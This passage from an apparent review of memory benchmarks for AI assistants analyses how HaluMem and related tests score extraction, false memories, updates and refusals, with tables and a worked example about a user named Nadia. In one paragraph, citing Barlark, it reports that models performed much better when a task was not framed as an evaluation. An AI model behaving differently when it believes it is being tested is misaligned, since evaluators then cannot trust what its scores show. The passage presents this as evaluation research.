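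An empty store has a perfect FMR, because $N_{\text{miss}}$ equals $N_D$, but it has a recall of zero and no accuracy score, since there are no extracted memory points to average. A system that stored only one correct fact would have perfect accuracy and perfect FMR. A real system, AtomMem, had the highest extraction accuracy in the HaluMem comparison in *TRUSTMEM* (2026), a paper on training models to keep reliable notes, but missed most of the useful memories.

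One way to correct for this is to compare how often a system stores gold memories (recall) with how often it stores distractors (1 minus FMR). In the example, System A stores 40% of the gold memories and no distractors, while System B stores 90% and 75%. A system that cannot tell gold memories from distractors would store both at about the same rate. On HaluMem-Medium, Mem0 stored 42.91% of the gold memories and 43.20% of the distractors, so its FMR of 56.80% is no evidence that it recognizes unconfirmed details. Supermemory and Memobase stored distractors at a higher rate than gold memories, with 48.23% against 41.53% for Supermemory and 19.22% against 14.55% for Memobase. Only MemOS stored gold memories at a clearly higher rate, with 74.07% against 55.06%. The gap between its two rates was smaller on HaluMem-Long, at 81.90% against 71.15%. MemOS has the lowest FMR on both datasets but appears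 to distinguish best between confirmed and unconfirmed details. The HaluMem paper shares several authors with the paper that introduced MemOS.

This comparison could be unfair to all the systems, because the two rates may follow different rules. Recall counts complete matches, but Chen and colleagues publish no separate instructions for scoring distractors and do not state whether a partial match counts as storing one. Distractors resemble true facts, so a correct note that "the user's friends are Linda and Joseph" partly matches the false "the user's friends are Linda and Mark". If the judge counts this as a stored distractor, a system with many correct notes would have a low FMR even if it never stored a false name. A tester should require the false detail, here Mark, to appear in the store.

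### False entries that F1 leaves out

An almost empty store gets a low F1 because its recall is low. But F1 uses target precision rather than accuracy, so extracted memory points on subjects outside the gold memories don't affect it. On HaluMem-Long, MemOS has an F1 of 82.11% but an accuracy of 43.77%. Its F1 would be about 57% with accuracy in place of target precision. Supermemory's F1 rose from 56.90% on HaluMem-Medium to 65.55% on HaluMem-Long, while its accuracy fell from 60.83% to 29.71%.

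The same thing would happen if System B invented 20 further facts about Nadia's holidays, pets and childhood, none covered by a gold memory. Its accuracy would drop from 0.85 to 17/40, or about 0.43, but its recall and target precision would stay the same, so its F1 would still be 0.95. A false note lowers F1 only if it concerns a gold subject. If the three distractors did, they would enter the target set, lowering target precision to 9/12 and F1 to 0.82.

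F1 is a harmonic mean, so it cannot be lower than both of the numbers it combines, and this gives a quick check on published tables. Yang and colleagues list MemOS with a "memory integrity" of 84.81%, a "memory accuracy" of 86.25% and an F1 of 79.70%, which is lower than both. The first figure is MemOS's weighted recall, whereas the listed F1 comes from its plain recall of 74.07%. The same column shows plain recall for the other baselines with HaluMem figures, such as Mem0 and Memobase, so MemOS's figure there is not directly comparable with theirs.

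Accuracy covers the entries that F1 omits, but it also has a problem. The published counts imply that the judge gave very low scores to memory points outside the target set. Mem0 extracted 16,291 memory points on HaluMem-Medium, and the 10,556 in the target set averaged 86.26%. For the overall accuracy to be 60.86%, the other 5,735 must have averaged only about 14%. Supermemory's 52,651 memory points outside the target set on HaluMem-Long averaged less than 4%.

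These averages seem too low for a judge that is supposed to accept any detail the dialogue supports. Perhaps most of the additional memory points were false. But the padding in HaluMem-Long contains many factual statements, and a note that Thomas Edison was born in Ohio would be accurate by this standard. The judge may instead have marked down details because they were missing from the gold list. In that case, System B's eight true additional details would score 0, and its accuracy would be 0.45 instead of 0.85. A tester could find out which explanation is right by reading about a hundred of the low-scoring memory points alongside the dialogue.

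### Can a stored distractor count as accurate?

The accuracy score could also err in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues instruct the judge to treat a detail as supported if the dialogue states it directly, but they don't specify that the user must be the one who states it. A distractor is by definition something the assistant states in the dialogue. If the assistant mentions Nadia's gym membership and she doesn't respond to the remark, a judge that follows the instructions literally would give "Nadia has a gym membership" 2 points. The same memory point would then count as false for FMR and true for accuracy.

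When the user answers the remark about Linda and Mark with the correct names, the judge has evidence of a conflict, which it is instructed to penalize. It is most likely to credit a distractor by mistake when the user ignores the remark and no gold memory covers the subject. If the judge credited all three of System B's distractors, System B's accuracy would rise from 0.85 to 1.00, equal to System A's.

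Results in *MemReader* (2026), a paper on models trained to extract memories, suggest that this may happen in practice. Its larger model has an FMR of 19.18% on HaluMem-Medium, which means it stored about 2,140 of the 2,648 distractors, but its accuracy is 91.98% and its target precision 99.91%. If each stored distractor were a separate memory point with a score of 0, an accuracy of 91.98% would require at least 26,700 memory points in total, more than the 22,551 that Supermemory extracted from the same conversations. The target precision is even harder to explain, because distractors resemble true facts and many of them should fall into the target set, where a precision of 99.91% allows almost no false entries.

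Other explanations are possible. The model may have combined distractors with true facts in the same memory point, which would earn half credit, or the FMR score may have counted partial matches as stored distractors. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, may also have been more lenient than GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave low scores to memory points outside the target set, which suggests that it did not routinely give full credit to everything in the dialogue. The results table in *MemReader* marks FMR as lower-is-better, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' definition, so a reader could mistake the 19.18% for a strength.

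A tester could prevent this error by giving the accuracy judge the list of distractors and having it score any match as 0. The judge could also accept the assistant's words as evidence of what it said or recommended, but require the user's confirmation for any fact about the user. This would be better than accepting only the user's own statements, which would be simpler but would penalize true notes about what the assistant said. A user may later ask which restaurant the assistant recommended, and LongMemEval includes questions of this kind.

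### Separating distorted facts from missing ones

HaluMem gives the same middle score to an incomplete note and a partly wrong one, although they need different fixes. *Ground Truth First* (2026), an evaluation built on scripted users, instead labels every fact in a user's script as correct, distorted or absent in the stored memory. It also classifies each error as an invention, a distortion or an attribution to the wrong person. It compared two ways of writing memory over 66 audits. A two-stage process stored 84.5% of the facts correctly, with an average of 4.0 errors per audit, while a single model call stored 74.6%, with 8.5 errors. The two-stage process used about 4.6 times as many tokens to write the memory.

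These labels were closely related to answer quality. The system answered 1.6% of questions wrongly when the related stored fact was correct and 24.2% when it was distorted or absent, so about three quarters of the answers in the second group were still right.

*TRUSTMEM* reports the share of writes that contain an error, where a write is any change the system makes to its store after reading new text. A judge checks each write for three faults: omission, corruption and hallucination. One system read that the mosaics in a church had not survived but stored a note saying they covered the walls, which is a corruption. Another read sample commands such as "add new email to contacts" and recorded that the user had added an email, which is a hallucination. The paper's own system omitted something in 8.08% of writes, corrupted a fact in 0.14% and hallucinated in 0.01%. These rates can't be compared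 with HaluMem's accuracy, because a write with five false notes counts only once. The system's training also rewarded it for avoiding these three faults, so it should do well on this test.

*DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants work with users over time, also reports precision and recall separately. Models with publicly available weights averaged 54.0% precision and 15.1% recall, which suggests that they stored too little rather than too much. Yet the system with the highest overall answer score, 74.9%, had only 18.6% recall. It scored 95.0% when given the correct memories, so the whole memory process lowered its score by about 20 percentage points, far less than its low recall might imply. Many gold memories are probably irrelevant to every test question.

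### Scoring whole records

Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* that a system can get a high share of details right and still store many unusable records. Their system, xmemory, stores facts in a schema, a fixed set of named fields such as job title, employer and start date. They propose scoring extraction at three levels. Field-level scores count individual values. Object-level accuracy is the share of records in which every field is correct. Output-level accuracy is the share of source documents for which every record is correct. If a system stores Nadia's name, employer and start date correctly but gets her title wrong, three of the record's four fields are correct, but the record counts as wrong at the object level.

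Small error rates add up quickly under the stricter measures. If $q_i$ is the probability of getting field *i* right when all earlier fields are right, the probability of a fully correct record with *m* fields is

$$P(\text{record correct}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_m$$

With 20 fields and a probability of 0.97 for each, only about 54% of records would be fully correct.

Petrov and colleagues tested this on insurance claims, running each system ten times. Their best version of xmemory had a field-level F1 of 97.53%, an object-level accuracy of 90.42% and an output-level accuracy of 62.67%. Field-level F1 differed by at most 2.4 percentage points across all nine systems, but output-level accuracy ranged from 34.00% to 62.67%. The stricter measure therefore separates systems that score almost the same on the usual one. The results do not show that xmemory is the best system, because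 Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an output-level accuracy of 61.67% and both scores varied by several points between runs. The researchers also work for the company that develops xmemory, and insurance claims are more orderly than conversations.

HaluMem has no fixed fields, but a tester could calculate a similar score as the share of sessions in which the system stored every gold memory and no false ones. This would be a demanding standard. In sessions with ten gold memories, a system that captured each with a probability of 0.90, like System B, would capture all ten only about 35% of the time if its misses were independent.

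### Limits on what a system should keep

None of HaluMem's extraction measures directly penalizes a system for storing too many true facts. *MEMAUDIT* (2026) addresses this by setting a budget for the size of the store. For each test case, it defines the possible notes, the space each takes up and the evidence each preserves. It then calculates the best store that fits the budget and measures how close the system's store comes to it. If the budget allowed only ten notes, the best store for Nadia would hold the ten gold memories, and System B would lose points for each distractor or minor detail it stored in their place. The score depends on the budget and the value assigned to each fact, both of which the test designer chooses.

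Some true facts should not be stored. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with persistent memory, notes that question-based benchmarks rarely test whether a system should have stored a fact or had permission to do so. HaluMem's gold memories specify what a system should store, but there is no matching list of true facts it should leave out. If Nadia mentions a medical diagnosis and asks the assistant not to keep it, an accurate note of it would still earn full marks for accuracy. A tester could add such facts to the conversations and count how many the system stores, as FMR does for distractors. Reporting that count next to recall would keep a system that stores nothing from gaining an advantage.

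## Scoring whether memories are updated correctly

HaluMem scores updating separately from extraction because a note that was true when stored can later become false. Each of its 3,122 updates pairs an earlier memory point with the version that should replace it, such as "Nadia is a research associate" with "Nadia is a senior researcher". After the session where the change comes up, the judge compares the system's notes with both versions and labels the update.

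### HaluMem's three update rates

The instructions that Chen and colleagues wrote for the judge contain four labels:

- *Correct* means that the notes include every detail of the new version and that the system has replaced the old version or marked it as outdated. Rewording is acceptable, but dates, numbers and names must match exactly.
- *Hallucination* means that the system wrote a new note on the right subject with false content, such as "Nadia is a lead researcher".
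- *Omission* means that the system wrote no new note on the subject, or wrote one that lacks key information, such as "Nadia got a promotion" without the new title.
- *Other* is for failures that do not clearly fit the descriptions of a hallucination or an omission.

The first three labels each have a rate:

$$\text{update accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{target}}}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{target}}}, \qquad \text{omission rate} = \frac{N_{\text{missed}}}{N_{\text{target}}}$$

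All three have the same denominator, $N_{\text{target}}$, the number of updates the system should have made. They add up to 100% unless the judge labels some cases "Other".

Suppose five things change for Nadia between June and September. She becomes a senior researcher, moves to a new flat, starts cycling to work, gets a new manager and switches from green tea to coffee. System A records only the cycling. System B records the promotion, the flat and the cycling, gets the new manager's name wrong and misses the switch to coffee. System A has an update accuracy of 20%, a hallucination rate of 0% and an omission rate of 80%. System B's rates are 60%, 20% and 20%, respectively.

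System A can have false notes despite its hallucination rate of 0%. If it had stored the original facts, it now has four outdated notes, which are memory hallucinations in the sense used so far. HaluMem's update hallucination rate counts only new false content, so outdated notes are counted in the omission rate. But an omission leaves an outdated note only if the system had stored the earlier version. A system that never recorded Nadia's taste for green tea has no outdated note when she switches to coffee. The judge already receives the text of the earlier version, so a tester could have it separate omissions that leave an outdated note from those that leave no note.

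HaluMem also counts incomplete updates in the omission rate. A partial match earns half credit in weighted recall for extraction, but a partial update earns none. A system that records most of each change can therefore get the same update score as one that misses every change, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many omissions were partial.

None of the three rates counts changes that the system should not have made. If Nadia spends a week in Lisbon and the system replaces her home city with Lisbon, the rates miss the error because there is no gold update for her home city. The error might lower the system's extraction accuracy, but only if the judge recognizes the new note as false. A tester could add remarks that sound like changes but are not, and count how often the system overwrites a true note.

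### The judge sees only ten notes

The update score depends partly on retrieval. For each update, the judge receives only the ten notes that the system's own search returns as most relevant to the target memory point, whereas for extraction it receives everything the system extracted from the session. If the system stored Nadia's new title but the search did not return it, the judge will label the update an omission.

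This search should be easier than one in normal use because it starts from the memory point itself rather than from a user's question, but it can still fail. In a similar check on LoCoMo, *EvalMem* added the text of the evidence to a simple search query and still missed 11.3% of the facts known to be in the store. Failures are probably more common in stores with many similar notes. MemOS extracted 71,793 memory points from the HaluMem-Medium conversations, or about 3,600 per user, compared with about 815 per user for Mem0. In a store as large as MemOS's, older notes on the same subject can fill all ten search results.

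The ten-note limit can also hide an error. If the ten notes include the new title but not the old one, the judge has no evidence that the system still lists both as current.

Memobase's search has no setting for the number of notes it returns, so Chen and colleagues limited its results to 250 tokens. The judge gets ten notes if they average 25 tokens and fewer if they are longer. Longer notes could therefore explain some of Memobase's missing updates.

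The method has the practical advantage of needing only a search function, so Chen and colleagues could score Zep's updates even though they could not score its extraction.

### Few wrong updates, but also few updates

The first three columns of figures in the table are Chen and colleagues' results. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of attempted updates that were wrong.

| Dataset | System | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Wrong, out of correct and wrong |
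|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | MemOS | 62.11% | 0.42% | 37.48% | 0.7% |
| Medium | Zep | 47.28% | 0.42% | 52.31% | 0.9% |
| Medium | Mem0 | 25.50% | 0.45% | 74.02% | 1.7% |
| Medium | Mem0-Graph | 24.50% | 0.26% | 75.24% | 1.1% |
| Medium | Supermemory | 16.37% | 1.15% | 82.47% | 6.6% |
| Medium | Memobase | 5.20% | 0.55% | 94.25% | 9.6% |
| Long | MemOS | 65.25% | 0.29% | 34.47% | 0.4% |
| Long | Zep | 37.35% | 0.48% | 62.14% | 1.3% |
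| Long | Supermemory | 17.01% | 0.58% | 82.42% | 3.3% |
| Long | Memobase | 4.10% | 0.36% | 95.38% | 8.1% |
| Long | Mem0-Graph | 1.47% | 0.04% | 98.40% | 2.6% |
| Long | Mem0 | 1.45% | 0.03% | 98.51% | 2.0% |

Every system except MemOS missed more than half of the updates on both datasets. The published hallucination rates are all below 2%, but Chen and colleagues warn that this does not show that the systems are good at avoiding false updates, because very few cases reach the updating step at all. Dividing by attempted updates corrects for this:

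$$\text{wrong share of attempts} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{correct}} + N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

In the example, System A got its only attempt right, so its share of wrong attempts is 0%. System B got one of four attempts wrong, so its share is 25%.

The correction makes a large difference for systems that rarely update. On HaluMem-Medium, Mem0 and Memobase have almost the same hallucination rate, at 0.45% and 0.55%, but Mem0 got 1.7% of its attempted updates wrong and Memobase got 9.6% wrong. On HaluMem-Long, Mem0 has the lowest hallucination rate, at 0.03%, or about one wrong update. But it attempted only about 46 updates, and its share of wrong attempts is about five times that of MemOS.

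These shares come from small numbers of errors. On HaluMem-Medium, Memobase made about 17 wrong updates and 162 correct ones, while Mem0 made 14 wrong and 796 correct. If the updates were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong updates would be about 6% to 15% for Memobase and 1% to 3% for Mem0, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Mem0-Graph made about eight wrong updates, and the difference between it and Mem0 could easily be due to chance.

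The recomputed shares are also upper estimates. An incomplete update is an attempt, but the judge labels it an omission, so the denominator leaves it out. If many of Mem0's omissions were incomplete updates, the true share of wrong attempts would be below 1.7%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the missing updates mainly to systems never having stored the original facts, but this does not quite fit the judge's instructions. A system that missed "research associate" in March but stored "senior researcher" in June would probably get full credit, because the new version is stored and there is no old one to replace. Failing to extract the new fact would therefore matter more than having missed the old one.

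Extraction can't explain all of the differences in update accuracy. Supermemory and Mem0 have similar recall on HaluMem-Medium, but Mem0 made 25.50% of the updates correctly and Supermemory 16.37%. Supermemory's recall was higher on HaluMem-Long than on HaluMem-Medium, but its update accuracy barely changed. It may have recorded changes incompletely, or the search may have failed to find the new versions in its much larger store. A tester could tell these explanations apart by searching the whole store for a sample of the missing updates.

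### Keeping the old version next to the new one

Suppose System B's store contains both "Nadia is a senior researcher" and "Nadia is a research associate", with no sign that the second is out of date. HaluMem's "Other" label seems to be the natural one. Under the benchmark's written criteria, the update is not correct, because the system neither replaced the old title nor marked it as outdated. It is also not clearly a hallucination or omission, since the new note is true and complete.

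The judge hardly ever used the label "Other". Mem0's three rates on HaluMem-Medium add up to 99.97%, which leaves about one update out of 3,122 for "Other". The largest remainder for any system on either dataset is 0.16%. Perhaps the systems almost never kept both the old and new versions, but it seems more likely that the judge gave such cases another label, probably "correct". Its instructions start with whether the notes include the new version, and the old version comes up only later, in the detailed criteria. System B's update accuracy would be 60% if the judge counted such cases as correct and 40% if it didn't. A separate count of updates that leave the old version active would remove this ambiguity.

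Whether a leftover note leads to a wrong answer depends on what the search returns and how the model uses it. HaluMem instructs every system's answering model to rely on the most recent memory when memories conflict, so a model given both job titles and their dates should choose "senior researcher". The instruction does not help if the search returns only the old title or if the notes have no dates. Zhao and Wu also found that a model given both versions may still answer with the old one.

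LongMemEval scores the answer rather than the stored memories, and its rule for changed facts is more lenient. A response may include the old value as long as it gives the new one as the answer to the question. This is reasonable for a reply such as "You were a research associate until June and are now a senior researcher", which is more informative than the new title alone. But the judge must be able to distinguish this reply from "You are a research associate or a senior researcher", which contains both titles but does not answer the question.

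Tanguturi extends his objection about reading the whole history to changed facts, arguing that LongMemEval tests override within one prompt, so no stored note has to change. The objection is right about full-context tests, where the score reflects how well the model reads. It is weaker when a memory system processes the sessions one by one and the model sees only what the system retrieves. The system must then extract and retrieve the new fact, so a correct answer is some evidence that it recorded the change, but not that it retired the old version. LongMemEval scores are therefore useful for judging whether users get current information, but developers have to inspect the store to know whether it contains outdated notes.

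MemoryAgentBench gives each fact a serial number, and a higher number means a more recent fact. The system does not have to work out from a conversation that something has changed, or when. Under these conditions, the simple rule of keeping only the latest value for each subject does well. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on withdrawing outdated notes, reports tests on the benchmark's shortest set of single-fact questions. A store that followed this rule led to 89.0% correct answers, compared with 58.3% for a store that kept every value. The paper's own, more elaborate method also reached 89.0%.

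Two features of this test make the result hard to apply to conversations. The facts follow fixed templates, so a program can easily detect that two of them concern the same subject, whereas a memory system in conversation has to recognize that "I've moved up at work" concerns Nadia's job title. The scoring also checks only whether the reference answer appears in the output, so an answer that listed both values would count as correct. Even with these advantages, the method of Zhou and colleagues fell to 4.0% on questions that combine several facts and to 0% on single-fact questions over the longest text, although these two tests had only 20 to 100 questions each.

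### Changes that are later reversed

A rule that always prefers the newest value should also handle a return to an earlier value, provided that the system records the return as something new. DynaMem-Bench tests such returns with its rollback questions. The systems in *EvalMem* averaged 47.3% on these questions, their lowest average for any question group and more than 13 percentage points below their average for the whole benchmark. Only three personas have rollbacks, so the figure reflects few distinct changes.

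When Nadia returns to her old job in October, a system that checks new facts against its existing notes will find "Nadia is a research associate" from March. If it treats the October statement as a duplicate and does nothing, its most recent title for her is still "senior researcher", and an instruction to trust the latest note will produce the wrong answer. A system that deleted the March note in June would not make this mistake, but it could no longer answer questions about her earlier career. Keeping both notes with start and end dates avoids both problems, as long as the system can reopen an old entry or write a second one with the same content.

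*EvalMem* reports the rollback result only as answer accuracy, so it is unclear how often this kind of duplicate check was the cause. A tester could find out by checking which value the system's store lists as current after the reversal, and from what date.

Neither DynaMem-Bench nor HaluMem requires a system to infer a change, because the dialogue in both is supposed to state each one.

### When outdated notes are worse than no memory

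Update scores do not measure how much harm a missed update causes. Zhou and colleagues measured this by comparing each type of memory with no memory. In their main test, a program has to choose a tool for each task, and a hidden rule determines which tool works. After a stable period the rule reverses, so the program's notes are wrong about which tool to use. They ran the test 50 times with 160 tasks per run.

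During the reversal, a program without memory succeeded on 30.9% of tasks. One that kept every note as current succeeded on only 21.0%. Zhou and colleagues express the harm as a share of the performance without memory:

$$\text{memory pollution index} = \frac{S_{\text{no memory}} - S_{\text{memory}}}{S_{\text{no memory}}}$$

Here *S* is the success rate. The index is (30.9 − 21.0)/30.9, or about 0.32, so the program lost about a third of the successes it would have had without the outdated notes. The success rates were nearly the same when the tools worked on real data files, at 29.8% with no memory and 20.3% with a store that kept everything.

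Keeping only the latest value did not help this time and also led to 21.0%, although the same rule did very well on MemoryAgentBench. The program recorded only tools that had worked, so while it kept following the old note and failing, it had no newer success to replace the note with. A user who corrects an assistant provides the new value, but an assistant that only notices that its suggestions no longer work has to withdraw the old note before it knows what should replace it.

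The method that Zhou and colleagues propose does this by counting evidence for and against each note. If *s* observations support a note and *f* contradict it, its estimated reliability is

$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

The system withdraws the note once it has at least five observations and *q* is below 0.3. Under this rule alone, a note with ten supporting observations would stay in use until 25 observations had contradicted it. A second rule therefore withdraws a note when it has at least three recent outcomes and fewer than 34% of them support it. Withdrawn notes remain in an archive and can return to use if the evidence changes again. This method succeeded on 95.0% of tasks during the reversal, and most of its errors came in the first few of those tasks. Without the withdrawal step, its success rate was 21.1%, about the same as for a store that kept everything.

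Waiting for several contradictions before updating a memory makes sense when a single failure might be an accident, but one clear statement that Nadia has a new position should be enough to update her job title. HaluMem applies this stricter standard by checking that the note is correct right after the session in which the user reports the change.

Fixed programs, not language models, made the choices in these tests. The results show how outdated notes can make performance worse than having no memory, but not how often a language model would follow such notes. Zhou and colleagues describe the general condition with three quantities. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the search returns the outdated note, $\eta$ the probability that the model follows it, and *b* the gain in accuracy from notes that are still correct. Memory is worse than no memory when

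$$\xi \eta > b$$

If the search returns an outdated note for 60% of questions and the model follows it half the time, the outdated notes cause errors on 30% of questions. Memory is then harmful overall unless the correct notes raise accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

The harm was much greater in a test with users' preferences. After the preferences reversed, the success rate was 13.8% with a store that kept everything and 83.7% with no memory. The high score without memory means that the task was mostly solvable without notes, so memory could add little. Over all phases of the test, the best version of the proposed method did no better than no memory, with a difference of 0.2 percentage points. The test is therefore good evidence that outdated preferences can do harm, but it does not show that a well-maintained memory is useful.

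Comparing an assistant that has memory with one that has none is most informative for requests that an assistant can handle reasonably well without notes. If Nadia asks for a restaurant, an assistant that knows nothing about her can still suggest a popular one, and an outdated preference may make the suggestion worse. If she asks for her current job title, an assistant without memory can only say that it doesn't know. Its accuracy on such questions is zero, so an assistant with an outdated note cannot score lower, but a confident wrong title may be worse for her than no answer.

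### Changes that the user never states

People often mention an event without explaining how it affects their preferences. In an example from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a user likes philosophical discussions in which the assistant asks probing questions. She later becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never tells the assistant that her preference has changed. An assistant that keeps asking probing questions has remembered what she said but is wrong about what she now wants.

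HorizonBench has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation averaging about 163,000 tokens. A program first decides which preferences change and which life event causes each change, and LLMs then write the conversations. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference, though later conversations sometimes reveal it. Each question offers five possible replies, and the model must choose the one that fits the user's current preferences. If a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference, so testers can separate outdated answers from other errors. If errors on these questions were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% would be outdated answers.

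All 25 models that Li and colleagues tested chose the outdated reply more often than that, and the difference was statistically significant for 23 of them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from random guessing. Scores this low are partly explained by how the researchers filtered the questions. They kept only those that five models had answered wrongly without the conversation history, which removed the questions on which a model's first guess is usually right. However, the preference for outdated replies remained when they made this filter less strict.

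Two of the newest models did no better with only the relevant conversations than with the full history, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. Finding the right passage was therefore not the main difficulty. The memory system Mem0 did about as well as the full history, and methods that selected passages by keyword, meaning or date lowered every model's accuracy. For example, a search for the user's preferred style of discussion is unlikely to return a conversation about her new job, because that conversation never mentions the preference.

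It is debatable whether a model should always infer the change. Someone who becomes chief executive may still like probing questions, and the benchmark's "correct" preference is the one that an LLM chose when it wrote the event. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and compared six related preferences before and after events that the participants had planned. Only 17.5% of the events changed at least two of the preferences by three or more points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that dropped a stated preference after every major event would therefore often be wrong. The benchmark partly allows for this by changing preferences after only 15% of life events and by including questions about preferences that have not changed. All 25 models were more accurate on those questions.

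Another late-2026 study, with nine models and 27,720 test items, reportedly found a larger gap. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) says the models were almost perfect when the user stated a change outright but only 2.2% to 13.3% correct when an event implied it, while people answered 93.3% of the same questions correctly. The article was written by an AI for a website of AI-written commentary, so its figures need checking against the study itself. If the figure for people is accurate, the implied changes were clear to human readers, and the objection that the answer is a matter of opinion has less force than it does for HorizonBench.

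Barlark also reports that accuracy rose by 52 percentage points when the researchers presented the task as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. But the models also began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. A developer who measured only changed preferences would see a large improvement and miss the new errors. Update tests should therefore include preferences that stay the same after an event, with a separate score for them.

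A memory system that infers changes also risks inventing them. Suppose Nadia's assistant concludes from her promotion that she now wants shorter answers and stores this as a fact. HaluMem's judge would probably mark the note as unsupported, because nothing in the dialogue says so, while a test like HorizonBench might reward the resulting answer. The system could instead keep her stated preference, note that it may be out of date, and have the assistant ask her the next time it matters. Neither benchmark can give credit for that question, because HaluMem's transcripts are fixed and HorizonBench requires the model to choose one of five replies.

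## Scoring answers: declining against making something up

"I don't know" is a correct abstention if the conversations don't contain the answer and an omission if they do, so a tester has to know which case applies to each question.

This example uses ten new questions about Nadia. Seven are answerable and concern facts that never changed, such as her employer's name, so outdated notes don't affect the results. The other three concern things she never mentioned, such as her salary. The table lists the five possible outcomes, the label HaluMem's judge should give each, and how often each occurs for Systems A and B.

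| Question | Reply | HaluMem label | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | Correct | 3 | 6 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | Hallucination | 0 | 1 |
| Answerable | Declines | Omission | 4 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | Declines | Correct | 3 | 1 |
| Unanswerable | Gives an answer | Hallucination | 0 | 2 |

System A is correct on 60% of the questions and makes nothing up. System B is correct on 70% but makes up answers to 30%. It names an employer that Nadia never mentioned and invents answers to two of the unanswerable questions.

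### How HaluMem labels an answer

Chen and colleagues report the share of all answers with each label, as they do for updates. Under a priority rule, the judge labels an answer that is both incomplete and false as a hallucination. Suppose a question asks where Nadia works and when she got her promotion. A reply that gives only a wrong date is a hallucination. If the date is right, the reply is an omission, because the judge requires every element of the reference answer. Irrelevant extra details don't count as a hallucination unless they contradict the known facts or change the conclusion.

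The "correct" label covers both right answers and justified refusals, so the three rates don't show how often a system gives each. A tester needs the results for each type of question to separate these, or to tell mistakes from inventions. Chen and colleagues show those results only in a chart.

### HaluMem's answer results

GPT-4o answered each question from the 20 memory points that the system's search ranked most relevant or, for Memobase, from up to 500 tokens of notes. The table adds a hypothetical system that declines every question. Its responses would be scored as correct on the 828 memory boundary questions and as omissions on all others.

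| Dataset | System | Correct | Hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | MemOS | 67.23% | 15.17% | 17.59% |
| Medium | Zep | 55.47% | 21.92% | 22.62% |
| Medium | Mem0-Graph | 54.66% | 19.28% | 26.06% |
| Medium | Supermemory | 54.07% | 22.24% | 23.69% |
| Medium | Mem0 | 53.02% | 19.17% | 27.81% |
| Medium | Memobase | 35.33% | 29.97% | 34.71% |
| Long | MemOS | 64.44% | 16.61% | 18.95% |
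| Long | Supermemory | 53.77% | 22.21% | 24.02% |
| Long | Zep | 50.19% | 22.51% | 27.30% |
| Long | Memobase | 33.60% | 29.46% | 36.96% |
| Long | Mem0-Graph | 32.44% | 21.82% | 45.74% |
| Long | Mem0 | 28.11% | 17.29% | 54.60% |
| Either | Always declines | 23.88% | 0% | 76.12% |

Between 15% and 30% of the answers were hallucinations, compared with fewer than 2% of the updates. Part of the reason is that a system has to reply to every question but writes nothing when it misses an update.

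Mem0 did worse on HaluMem-Long than on HaluMem-Medium, even though its hallucination rate was slightly lower. Its accuracy fell by almost half and its omission rate nearly doubled. With omissions excluded, hallucinations rose from 27% to 38% of its answers.

Mem0's accuracy on HaluMem-Long is only about four percentage points higher than that of a system that always declines to answer. Mem0 stored just 3% of the gold memories, so many of its correct answers were probably refusals. If it correctly declined all 828 boundary questions, it answered only about 147 of the other 2,639 correctly.

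The instructions to the answering model may have raised the hallucination rates. Chen and colleagues used the prompts that each memory system's developers publish, and none includes an instruction to decline if the notes lack the answer. All of them limit the reply to about six words, which leaves little room to correct a false premise. The prompts for MemOS and Supermemory also allow the model to use general knowledge to interpret or complete a note. A tester could add a sentence that permits refusals and rerun the questions to see how much of the hallucination rate comes from the prompts.

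### Unmentioned facts and false premises

The assistant should decline to answer a question about Nadia's salary, but if asked "How long has Nadia been a lead researcher?", it should correct the false premise by replying that she is a senior researcher and has been since June. A reply of only "Since June" is harder to label because it accepts the false title without repeating it, and HaluMem's instructions don't cover such replies.

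LongMemEval's 30 unanswerable questions, which Wu and colleagues made by altering answerable ones, fall between these two cases. In the fish tank example, the user has a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon tank, and the conversations neither mention nor rule out a 30-gallon one. The expected reply is more helpful than "I don't know" because it tells the user what the misunderstanding is.

*EvalMem* treats a refusal as the ideal response to every unanswerable question in DynaMem-Bench, including those about outdated or contradicted facts. A question that assumes Nadia is still a research associate might therefore call for a refusal in DynaMem-Bench and a correction in HaluMem. Refusal rates from the two benchmarks are not equivalent, even if the judges are equally strict.

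BEAM also tests how an assistant responds when the user has said two incompatible things. In one conversation, the user says they have never attended a property webinar or an investor meetup, but also mentions attending a webinar. When asked about this later, the assistant should point out both statements and ask which is correct. In the main comparison by Tavakoli and colleagues, no method scored above 0.06 out of 1 on these questions, even though abstention scores reached 0.83.

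### The score of a system that always declines

A system that declines every question gets a score equal to the share of unanswerable questions. That share is 23.9% on HaluMem, 22.5% on the full ten-conversation LoCoMo set, 17.9% on DynaMem-Bench, 10% on BEAM and 6% on LongMemEval. 30% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a working memory on HaluMem but much better evidence on LongMemEval.

The share of unanswerable questions also affects comparisons between systems. If *u* is this share, and Systems A and B behave as they did on the ten questions, their accuracies are

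$$\text{A} = \tfrac{3}{7}(1-u) + u, \qquad \text{B} = \tfrac{6}{7}(1-u) + \tfrac{1}{3}u$$

The same two systems can rank differently depending on the share of unanswerable questions. If 6% of the questions were unanswerable, as in LongMemEval, System B would lead by 83% to 46%. At HaluMem's 24%, it would lead by 73% to 57%. Above about 39%, System A would lead.

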